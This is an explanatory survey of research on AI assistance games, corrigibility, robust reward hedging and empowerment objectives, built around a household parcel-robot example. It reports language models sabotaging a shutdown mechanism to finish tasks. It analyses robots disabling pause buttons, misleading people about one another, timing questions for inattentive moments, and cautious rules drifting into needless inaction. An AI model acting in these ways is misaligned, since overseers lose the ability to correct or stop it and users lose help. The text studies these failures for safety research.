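The assistant is even more sensitive to such errors when it also has a goal of its own. Suppose the hotel pays it a commission and w = 0.5. If Alice's answers are always right, the assistant asks her as long as the commission is worth less than 5 points. If 1% of her answers are misleading, that limit falls to about 0.83. Mistaken refusals are rare, but each one loses Alice 45 points on average, while a correct refusal saves her only 5.

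Neth also questions whether such an agent would value learning. The standard proof that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can avoid information because it might mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and an agent that knows it may update wrongly can sometimes do better by refusing free information.

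Deferring also differs from learning. A robot that defers must do what the human decides, but one that only listens can choose for itself, so an agent that always wants to hear from people could still ignore them. At ε = 2%, listening to Alice is worth 40 because the assistant books whatever she says, while deferring to her is worth slightly less.

Neth accepts that a robot should sometimes overrule people who make mistakes, if the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want, and specifying the right initial beliefs may be just as hard.

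### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

In the basic game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) drops this assumption but keeps w = 1 and a rational human. In the paper's example, an assistant writes code to delete files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

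| Human's system | Value of running old-style code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which kind of code it has written. Their best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about modern code. This is worth 1.75, because old-style code does little harm on the wrong system and the human can now infer from a question that the code is modern.

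Giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant asked about both kinds of code when the human knew only the first digit of the version number. When the human knew the full number, the best plan was to run one kind of code without asking, and the average value rose from 1 to 1.33. Adding a limited message channel can also reduce how often the assistant asks. But if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, at least one optimal plan is to always defer to the human.

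The human gains on average from each of these actions the agent takes without asking, so the agent's failure to defer is harmful only if the payoffs leave out something the human cares about. Private information is more worrying when the agent has its own goal, because the agent may benefit from withholding it.

### Making coordination easier

These results assume that the human and robot have already found the best pair of policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets them learn separately instead. Their shortfall is the sum of a coordination loss and the shortfall of an imagined planner who chooses both policies. The coordination loss depends on how well the robot keeps up with changes and how often the planner switches strategy. The guarantee still assumes that the human and robot share a payoff and that the human follows the learning algorithm the paper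 constructs.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac aim for coordination in a single step. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks beside the stack, while shape B needs one beside it and one on top. The human wants A and places a block beside the stack. A robot that assumes the human is simply building reasons that someone who wants B would do this half the time, so the odds of A double. If it initially gave A less than a one-in-three chance, it still favours B and puts its own block on top. Starting on top would have made the robot certain of B, so the human has no way to get shape A.

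Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the human anticipates this reasoning. Someone who wanted B would start on top, because that move is unambiguous, so the robot infers A from a block placed beside the stack. The human can now get either shape, whatever the robot initially believed. This requires a nearly rational human who considers how the robot will interpret each move, a list of goals that includes the true one, and signals that carry no penalty. Real people are less dependable, since those who tried to teach in Milli and Dragan's experiment did so inconsistently.

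### Putting deference above everything else

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result requires an agent that already pursues the human's utility, which is hard to achieve. It offers a way to make an agent with any goal accept shutdown. This would suit an agent with a mixed objective, because the off-switch theorem doesn't cover the agent's own goal.

Another approach is to rank the objectives instead of blending them. Benavoli and colleagues show that if the value of obeying a shutdown instruction is added to the value of the task, no robot can be both useful and reliably willing to shut down. They propose *lexical priority*, under which no amount of success at the task can make up for evading the instruction. Writing the priority into a model's instructions isn't enough. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including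 GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's messages.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds the ranking into the agent's utility. Its five objectives, from highest to lowest priority, are waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The utility is a weighted sum of these objectives, with weights far enough apart that a lower objective can never outweigh a higher one.

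For example, suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective and acting without approval scores −1, a weighted difference of 86. After weighting, acting can outscore waiting by at most 44 on truthfulness, 21 on caution and 20 on the task, a total of 85, so the agent waits whatever the task is worth within that range.

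In the mixed objective, the robot's reason to defer depends on its estimate of h, and a large enough gain for the robot itself always outweighs that reason. Here the agent earns a fixed reward for deferring, and the task's value is limited so that no gain can outweigh that reward. A designer could make a mixed objective the lowest of the five, as long as its value was limited in the same way. The robot would then wait for approval even if it badly misjudged what the resident wanted.

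Errors in the five scores can still cause failures. The paper's bound on the probability of failure in a single round is proportional to the error and grows as the safety margins shrink. With the weights above, the margin for waiting is 86 − 85 = 1, so an error of 0.1 in the total utility allows a failure rate of 40% or more. Larger weights can widen the margins, but they also magnify errors in the scores they multiply.

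An agent that always waits for approval depends heavily on whoever gives it, even if that person is a toddler. The paper proves that accepting correction and benefiting the human are logically independent, then guarantees a benefit by adding two conditions from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). The human must be *vigilant*, requesting shutdown whenever they would expect to do better with the agent off. Shutdown must also do no harm on average, because an agent that makes itself indispensable could otherwise keep even a vigilant human from switching it off.

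The paper's guarantee of a net benefit over repeated rounds also requires the worst expected round to be worth at least as much as the best possible one. Under the paper's definitions, this is almost never true.

Carey and Everitt require the agent's policy to ensure that the human is vigilant, since the agent can influence what the human knows when they decide. A robot with its own goal may have no incentive to do this. If the parcel robot waits to ask until the resident is on the phone, it tells no lies and would obey a refusal, but it has picked a moment when the resident isn't vigilant.

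## Hedging across several models of the human

A robot that suspects its model of the resident is wrong can keep several models and look for an action that does well under more than one. Suppose a parcel arrives for the resident. The robot can unpack it and put the contents away (X), leave it unopened on the kitchen table (Y), or do nothing, which leaves the parcel in the storeroom. Under Model 1, the resident likes to find everything put away. Under Model 2, they hate other people opening their post.

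| Action | Model 1 (probability 0.7) | Model 2 (probability 0.3) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: unpack it | 10 | −8 | 4.6 | −8 |
| Y: leave it on the table | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the average picks X, while one that maximises the worst case picks Y. Alamdari and colleagues tried a worst-case variant in gridworlds. A robot with a *no-harm rule* discards any action that at least one model rates below doing nothing, then picks the action with the best average among the rest, which is also Y. The robot can instead ask the resident, or abstain if they can't be reached.

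### What each rule costs when one of the models is right

Of the three acting rules, averaging has the highest average score per parcel, but the resident loses 8 points on 30% of parcels. Choosing Y scores 0.9 points less than X on average, and 6 points less whenever Model 1 is right. If the resident answers correctly, asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9 points, so it beats X as long as being asked lowers the resident's utility by less than 3.3 points. Abstaining without asking forgoes the 4.6 points that X averages.

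Worst-case choice and the no-harm rule can disagree. Suppose the robot could also remove only the outer box, which is worth 9 under Model 1 and 1 under Model 2. The no-harm robot does this, for an average of 6.6. The worst-case robot still chooses Y, because Y is worth 3 in its worst case and removing only the outer box is worth 1.

Both cautious rules tend towards inaction as the set of models grows. If the robot adds a model in which X and Y are each worth −1, it leaves the parcel in the storeroom under both rules, however improbable that model is. If each model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rating a good action as harmful, the no-harm rule permits that action 60% of the time with 10 models, 8% with 50 and 0.6% with 100.

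The worst-case robot has no reason to act if even one of its models implies that nothing it does will help. If the resident might be away, so that X and Y are both worth 0, the worst case for Y is no better than the worst case for idling. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the same problem in training. An agent that maximises its worst-case value across many environments has no incentive to do better in any environment than the best it could do in the worst one. In the paper's experiments, agents trained this way didn't perform capably in any environment.

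With a mixed objective, the robot's choice can depend on whether caution is a term in the objective or a rule that forbids harmful actions. Suppose the delivery company wants the empty box back, so X scores *a* points more than Y on the robot's own goal. If the human term is the worst-case value, Y leads by 11 points on that term, and the robot switches to X once (1 − w)·*a* exceeds 11w. At w = 0.5, *a* must exceed 11, but at w = 0.1 it only has to exceed about 1.2. A no-harm rule that applies to every action blocks X however large *a* is. The methods below give the agent no separate goal of its own, so their results concern w = 1.

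### Inverse reward design

The robot has to get its set of models from somewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the reward that a designer wrote and treat it as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so it is informative only about those. Their model of the designer is a version of the noisily rational human:

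P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment)

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. If the training environment contains no lava, a true reward that penalises lava explains the written reward as well as one that doesn't. The robot therefore stays unsure whether the true reward penalises lava, even if the written reward gives lava a definite score.

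*Inverse Reward Design* tested hedging in Lavaland, a grid where the designer planned for grass, dirt and a target, but 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. The robot sampled possible rewards and planned for the worst of them. It reliably avoided lava in simple versions, where it had a detector for each kind of terrain. In a harder version, it had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still mostly avoided lava if the designer's reward was fitted directly to those numbers. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could easily label some lava as the target.

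Worst-case planning can reach a different decision when a constant is added to every value under one model. Adding 20 under Model 2, for example, makes X worth 12, Y 23 and doing nothing 20. This changes no comparison within Model 2, but the worst case is now 10 for X and 4 for Y, so the robot unpacks the parcel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure each reward from a reference point. Setting the starting state to zero makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very unsure. In their tests, the best reference was the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produced in training, but they expect the right choice to vary. The no-harm rule avoids the problem by comparing each action with doing nothing under the same model.

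The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The paper suggests that the robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

### Between the average and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer choose a point between averaging and extreme caution. Their agent learns a probability for each possible reward, for instance from demonstrations, and maximises

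λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × (average value over the worst few per cent of cases)

Suppose the second part covers the worst 10% of cases. In the parcel example, these all fall under Model 2, so X scores 4.6λ − 8(1 − λ) and Y scores 3.7λ + 3(1 − λ). The robot unpacks the parcel only if λ is above about 0.92. An improbable model no longer rules out an action on its own. For example, if another model with a 1% probability gives Y a value of −20, the worst 10% of cases for Y still average 0.7, and the robot still prefers Y to doing nothing.

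Their first experiment used a factory machine that ages in four stages. Neglecting it usually costs little but is occasionally very expensive. An agent that averaged over 2,000 sampled costs never replaced any parts. An agent that considered only the worst 1% of them sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Intermediate settings slightly reduced average value but greatly improved results in the bad cases.

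In the second experiment, the agent saw one demonstration that kept to white squares, then had to decide whether to take a short cut across red ones. The averaging agent took the short cut. The cautious agent's choice again depended on the reference point for its losses. It avoided red if it measured them relative to the demonstrator. If it measured them in absolute terms, it crossed one red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too and the short cut used fewer of them. An older method that planned purely for the worst case also avoided red, but wandered about before leaving.

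Brown and colleagues compared the methods on rewards drawn from the agent's own probability distribution. This is a fair test of how well an agent handles uncertainty, but it can't show what happens when the true reward isn't among the candidates. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to tasks with continuous states and actions.

More recent work often replaces value with *regret*, the gap between an action and the best action under the same model. The largest regret is 11 for X (under Model 2), 6 for Y (under Model 1) and 10 for doing nothing (under Model 1). Minimising the largest regret therefore selects Y, and it still does if we add a model in which nothing helps or one in which X and Y are each worth −1. Using regret instead of value therefore favours inaction much less.

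In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) compared these rules when training a small language model on a learned reward. A stronger reward model, not used in training, stood in for people's true preferences. The table gives each method's largest improvement before further training made the results worse.

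| Training method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| One reward model, no hedging (PPO) | 1.20 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |

Worst-case value did worse than no hedging. Wang and colleagues explain that its penalty ignores which answers the learned reward ranks highest, and so discards useful information. They prove that if this ranking is correct, minimising regret does at least as well. But minimising regret has its own form of paralysis, because the best policy approaches giving every answer the same probability as the set of possible rewards grows. For a household robot, choosing among all its possible actions with equal probability would be much worse than doing nothing.

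*Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) also measures loss against each model's own optimum, but it recommends a set of actions instead of one. With a loss limit of 6, the parcel robot would offer only Y. With a limit of 11, it would offer all three options and leave the choice to someone else.

### When none of the models is right

Now suppose the parcel is a surprise present for someone else who lives in the flat, so the storeroom is the only safe place for it. Leaving it on the kitchen table is truly worth −20, and unpacking it is worth −15, since the other person might not notice it on a shelf. The averaging robot unpacks it and loses 15 points. The worst-case robot, the no-harm robot and a robot that minimises its worst regret all leave it on the table and lose 20.

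The robot could not have detected the problem from its numbers. Y is worth 4 under one model and 3 under the other, so it looks like the least controversial option. These rules protect the resident when the models disagree, but here both models miss the same thing. Inverse reward design has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot in Lavaland described terrain only by its colour values, probably none of its candidate rewards would be close to the true one.

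One response is to define the set so broadly that the truth is likely to be in it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst of all rewards that have a given correlation r with a proxy reward, as measured on the behaviour of a trusted reference policy. If the true reward is in this set, the new policy improves on the reference by at least

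r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(D − g²)

Here g is the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, and D measures how far the new behaviour departs from the reference. With r = 0.6 and g = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.4 if D = 5. If D = 13, the bound is −1.2, which does not rule out harm. The bound holds only if the new policy never does anything the reference policy never does.

Such a broad set can make the agent overcautious, so Liu, Sun and Zheng also tried a narrower one that contains only weighted sums of known features. They tested both versions in simulations taken mostly from Pan and colleagues, including the COVID task whose proxy reward omits political cost. The narrower version did better against the worst reward built from the known features. When the test rewards included features absent from training, its results got worse, while the broad version's results hardly changed. There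 is no principled way to choose r, so they picked the value that gave the best worst-case score.

*SafeCommit* (2026) certifies an agent's actions against a set of plausible worlds and adds an explicit error term for any world missing from the set that bears on safety. It recommends covering dangerous possibilities well rather than trying to describe everything. By that standard, the parcel robot needn't know who has a birthday, but its models should include the possibility that a parcel is secret.

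Asking can help even when every model is wrong, if the resident is free to answer "neither". But the robot must still recognise that it should ask. A robot that asks only when its models disagree about an action would put the parcel on the table without asking. Milli and colleagues' proposed test for missing features relies on orders that the robot's model can't explain, so it works only if the resident has already given some.

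Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe an agent that asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is unlike those it has met before. They show why some such help is needed with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and an agent on its own can't tell which is which. They prove that when the agent has a mentor, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero over time.

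Progress may be very slow. The bound on the total shortfall grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With n = 10, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps. The proof also assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. The present comes in the same brown box as everything else, so it would not look unfamiliar to the robot.

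### Learning over repeated rounds

A robot that delivers parcels every day can also learn from how earlier choices turned out. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies this in assistance games that repeat for many rounds, each with a reward between 0 and 1. *Assistance regret* compares the total reward that the human and assistant earn with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

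The guarantee is for 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that best total. If the best fixed pair would have averaged 0.9 per round, the learners approach at least 0.57. The shortfall from this guaranteed level grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the human and assistant agree beforehand on a code for signalling changes of policy, the rate improves to √T, and halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

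The guarantee holds even if the human's preferences change every round, as long as the sequence is fixed before play begins. It fails if an adversary can choose each preference after watching the earlier rounds. Suppose the resident wants one of three drinks but has only two buttons for telling the robot which. A fixed code chosen in hindsight to ignore the rarest request would succeed at least two thirds of the time. During play, the robot can link each button to at most one drink with a probability above one half, so the adversary can always pick a drink that will be served correctly no more than half the time. The resident and robot then fall short of the best code by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play.

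This example doesn't rule out the 63% standard, because 63% of two thirds is 42%. An example with ten drinks and nine buttons rules it out, because the best code then succeeds at least 90% of the time, and 63% of 90% is 57%, which is above a half. Real residents aren't adversaries, but their tastes may shift in response to what the robot does, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The assistant also sees the reward after each round, so it needs no list of candidate preferences. A robot in its position would learn immediately that it had spoiled the surprise, but it would still have spoiled it once. And a robot that could observe the resident's true welfare would have little need for Û_H.

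### Hedging about the AI

Just as a robot can be uncertain about the human, a designer can be uncertain whether an AI is trustworthy. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, model this with a medical treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows how many patients need treatment and decides which facts about the patients to show the AI. The AI reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment, and the designer treats any group in which the AI says at least half the patients need it. An aligned AI reports truthfully, while a misaligned one tries to do as much harm as possible, though its report must fit the known totals.

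Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the AI sees an attribute that splits them into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI says so, for a payoff of 0.4 per patient. At worst, the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do, which fits the known total because two thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer then treats the larger group, none of whom need it, for a payoff of −0.6. If the designer shows the AI nothing and treats nobody, the payoff is 0.

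A middle course is to use an attribute that separates just under 20% of patients from the rest. The AI then can't claim that half of the larger group need treatment, because too few patients need it overall. It can affect only the smaller group, so the payoff lies between about −0.2 and 0.2. For a designer who puts weight p on the best case and 1 − p on the worst, ignoring the AI is best when p is below a half, full trust is best when p is above two thirds, and the middle course is best in between. Fudenberg and Liang find such a "hedge point" when between a third and two thirds of a group need treatment. Outside that range, a middle course is never strictly better than both full trust and ignoring the AI, because the best case improves and the worst case deteriorates at a constant rate.

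The designer limits the damage by limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If 25% need treatment and the AI can single out only 1% of patients, it can cause at most 1% to receive treatment wrongly. This holds whether the AI is hostile or mistaken, so the designer doesn't have to foresee how the AI's model of the patients will be wrong. But the worst case is probably too pessimistic for an agent with a mixed objective, because such an agent doesn't aim to harm anyone and does damage only through its errors or in pursuit of its own goal.

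## Preserving the human's options instead of estimating their goals

Hedging still requires a list of things the resident might want, and what they actually want may not be on it. Another approach replaces the human term with a measure of what the resident can do. By keeping the hallway clear, a robot helps them reach the kitchen, the bathroom or the front door, even if it doesn't know where they are going.

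The usual measure of a person's options is *empowerment*. In the simplest case, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the person can bring about within a set number of steps. If the resident can walk from the hallway into any of three rooms or stay put, they have four outcomes and log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If parcels block two of the doors, two outcomes remain, which is 1 bit. Opening a second door into a room they can already reach doesn't increase their empowerment, because it adds no new outcome.

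Counting outcomes is misleading when chance decides between them. If a faulty lift stops at a random floor whichever button the resident presses, they could end up on any floor but can't control which. The full definition therefore uses *mutual information*, which measures how much we can learn about the resulting state from a person's actions. The definition takes the highest value that any pattern of actions could give, which is zero for the faulty lift.

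### Tests against goal inference

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants with the reward

(general reward) + c × (human's empowerment)

The general reward covers aims unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. If the general reward is the robot's own goal, this is a mixed objective, and c corresponds to w/(1 − w).

In the first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and only the assistant could move them. The table shows the share of 100 trials in which the person reached their goal and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

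| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster when the list of candidate goals was short and included the true one. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence that could have corrected its mistake, so the block stayed there. This happened even when every square was a candidate, and the true goal was therefore on the list, because the assistant acted before it had learned enough. Du and colleagues point out that switching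 to empowerment at that moment would solve the problem, because moving the block gives the person another place to go.

In another experiment, 20 people played Lunar Lander with a copilot that could override their controls. Adding an empowerment bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. True empowerment takes too long to compute during play, so the bonus measured how widely the lander's final positions varied after ten random sequences of actions. The copilot learned to keep the craft slow and stable. When the bonus's weight, c, was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered without ever landing.

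*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) used a simpler measure of options, the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, is likely to reach within n steps. A helper can estimate this by watching the leader. When n was large enough, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open for the leader. In another layout, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead end. The helper kept out of the way when n was large but blocked the entrance when n was small, because a dead end offers few next moves.

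In a foraging game where it took two agents to collect each apple, the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's actual reward. In a game of tag, helpers protected the leader better than agents trained on the leader's reward, perhaps because the leader's options gave them feedback at every step. Franzmeyer and colleagues did not compare their method with goal inference. They argue that goal inference would need demonstrations of good play that the leader can't give until it has a good helper.

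In these two games, the helper measured choice by how evenly the leader's policy spread probability over its possible next moves. This confuses choice with indecision, because a leader with no idea what to do scores higher than one with an obvious best move.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, over a long enough horizon, a person's empowerment sets a lower limit on their reward, averaged over all the goals they might have. The proof assumes that the person is noisily rational and can reach every state, and that their possible rewards are spread uniformly over states. It does not guarantee a minimum reward for the goal they actually have. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to coding assistants, which might write boilerplate or helper functions without knowing what the programmer intends. In its user study, programmers preferred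 the resulting assistant to a baseline.

### Power as the ability to attain goals

Empowerment, as originally defined, counts outcomes that a person could reach in principle but would never manage to reach in practice. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that allows for human error. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar measure from explicit axioms.

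The robot doesn't guess which goal a person has. For each goal they might have, it predicts how they would act and calculates C, the probability that they would attain the goal, discounted for delay. The person's power is then

I = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

Squaring C favours reliable options. A resident who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in total, each goal has C = ½. The squares add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits, the same as having no choice.

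For several people, the robot calculates

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

where a higher ξ means more aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1 and two people who have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. Reducing one of them to 0 bits raises that person's term to 1, so P falls however much the other gains. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last binary choice in this way.

The protection is weaker in larger groups. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum falls to 1.25, so P rises. A condition in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper implies that protecting one person from a loss that benefits k others requires ξ to be at least log₂(k + 1), which is about 20 for a million people.

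A similar formula combines power over time and penalises periods of low power more than it rewards periods of high power. With typical settings, having 2 bits of power today and 2 tomorrow scores higher than having 1 today and 3 tomorrow. The robot maximises the result *softly*, choosing among its actions much as a noisily rational person would. The measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and maximising it fully could drive those to very low levels, much like the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

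The 2025 paper tested the method in a small gridworld where a locked door separated one simulated person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical.

These robots have no goal of their own, but Heitzig and Potham also suggest constraining robots that do, so that they may take only actions that don't reduce people's power in the long run. A delivery robot could then take any route that met this constraint, although sometimes no action might meet it.

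### Guarding against dependence on the robot

A robot could increase the resident's power by making itself indispensable. For example, it could unlock the storeroom whenever the resident asks instead of giving them a key. If the robot never fails, both options give the resident the same access.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot plan as if it might stop working at any step, with a probability higher than the rate at which it discounts the future (over 1% per step if γ = 0.99). Giving the resident the key is then better, because the key works without the robot. They also suggest that the robot assume it might become corrupted and start to minimise human power, which would favour arrangements that a hostile robot couldn't exploit. Both additions are optional, and neither paper tests them.

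### The behaviour model is still there

C, the measure of people's power, depends on how the robot expects people to act, so a wrong behaviour model distorts it. The 2025 version models people as acting partly from habit and partly from noisily rational choice, and it requires knowing what each person believes about other people's behaviour. It also makes the deliberately unrealistic assumption that people expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. This gives the robot a reason to make binding promises and label its buttons clearly.

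A robot that overestimates people's rationality can offer them too many options. Suppose it offers the resident a menu of dinners, each satisfying a different goal. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, the best number of dinners is about e^β − 1, where β is the resident's rationality.

| | Robot believes β = 2 (correct) | Robot believes β = 4 (too high) |
|---|---|---|
| Dinners offered | 6 | 54 |
| Chance of choosing the right one, as the robot predicts | 60% | 51% |
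| Actual chance | 60% | 12% |
| Power, as the robot predicts | 1.1 bits | 3.8 bits |
| Actual power | 1.1 bits | −0.3 bits |

The longer menu leaves the resident with less power than if the robot had served a single dish without asking.

The same kind of error affects how often the robot checks an order. If it correctly thinks the resident gives the wrong order 10% of the time, it asks for confirmation once (for γ = 0.99), and only 1.2% of the orders it carries out are wrong. By the same formula, a robot that thinks the error rate is 1% obeys immediately, so if the true rate is 10%, one in ten of the orders it carries out is wrong.

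Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lead to "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour. In the menu example, the robot's mistake more than triples its estimate of how well it is doing. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

### Side effects

The robot may disable its pause button. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the button working only if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one in eleven steps. In an assistance game, a person who often wants to pause the robot gives it evidence that it is doing something wrong. Heitzig and Potham's robot forms no beliefs about what people want, so it counts expected pauses only as lost help. It usually disables a button that would destroy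 it, because the loss of help would be permanent.

It may also mislead people about each other. For example, two flatmates might both want the kitchen, and each can insist or give way. The probabilities come from an example in the 2025 paper.

| | Chance that each gets what they want |
|---|---|
| Both insist | 1/6 each |
| One insists, the other gives way | 1 and 1/3 |
| Both give way | 3/4 each |

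A rational flatmate gives way if they expect the other to insist, and insists if they expect the other to give way. The robot achieves the highest total power by convincing each flatmate that the other will insist, so that both give way. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

Power can also move between people. The robot divides resources equally if power grows in proportion to resources, but it may give everything to one person if power grows with the square of resources, despite its aversion to inequality. The robot can also gain more power than the people it serves. In one example, it opens boxes of switches and hands over those with labels that people can read. It keeps the rest, which are more numerous, because handing them over would take time and help nobody.

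An objective based on options can also lead a robot to take options away. In another example, the robot can give someone with about 100 attainable goals a pill that causes a permanent coma, but it does so only if the chance of their taking the pill at each step is below roughly one in a million. Few people would object to withholding such a pill, but the same reasoning applies less strongly to any choice that might limit someone's later options.

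### Options and welfare

The main objection is that people care about some options far more than others. If the resident can reach 100 equally accessible outcomes, losing one reduces their empowerment by log₂(100/99), or about 0.015 bits, even though it might be the outcome they want most, such as the baby having somewhere to play. If one bit is worth one delivery point, a parcel robot at w = 0.5 would cover the play area for any gain above 0.015 points.

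The result also depends on how the robot divides the world into outcomes. If its model distinguishes a hundred ways to arrange a bookshelf but has only one entry for the baby's sleep, the bookshelf will get far more weight. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure or leave it open to manipulation. They suggest treating every state of the world as a possible goal, but the robot's model still determines what counts as a separate state. Alamdari and colleagues' agents use value functions to represent what others could go on to achieve, so they depend similarly on which value functions they start with.

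Supporters can reply that options are useful for most goals, and that a robot which preserves them is less likely to block the person's actual goal because of a confident mistake. The grid experiment supports this when the candidate goals are wrong or too numerous, but goal inference did better when it had a short, correct list. Heitzig and Potham also describe a compromise in which the robot starts with all goals equally weighted and gradually gives more weight to those the person seems to have. The faster it learns, the more it behaves like an ordinary assistant, vulnerable to the same errors about what the person wants.

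### When helping one person limits another

A robot that clears the hallway for the resident by stacking parcels outside a neighbour's door gives the resident more options but leaves the neighbour with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested for this effect on small grids with an assistant, the user it served and a bystander. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the random one.

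| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues think the behaviour model explains the difference in the last row, where the empowerment assistant protected the bystander better. That assistant uses a crude model of the bystander, assuming that they move at random, so its predictions already allow for their movements. The goal-inferring assistant has no such model and seems to treat those movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, which it can remove by freezing the bystander.

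Some of the harm was a failure to help. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user had no reason to go to that corner. An assistant acting at random would sometimes move it, but compared with having no assistant, the bystander may have lost nothing. The definition also counts any drop in empowerment, however small, so a rate near 50% could come from an assistant that helps bystanders as often as it hinders them. The 96% rate is therefore the clearest evidence of harm.

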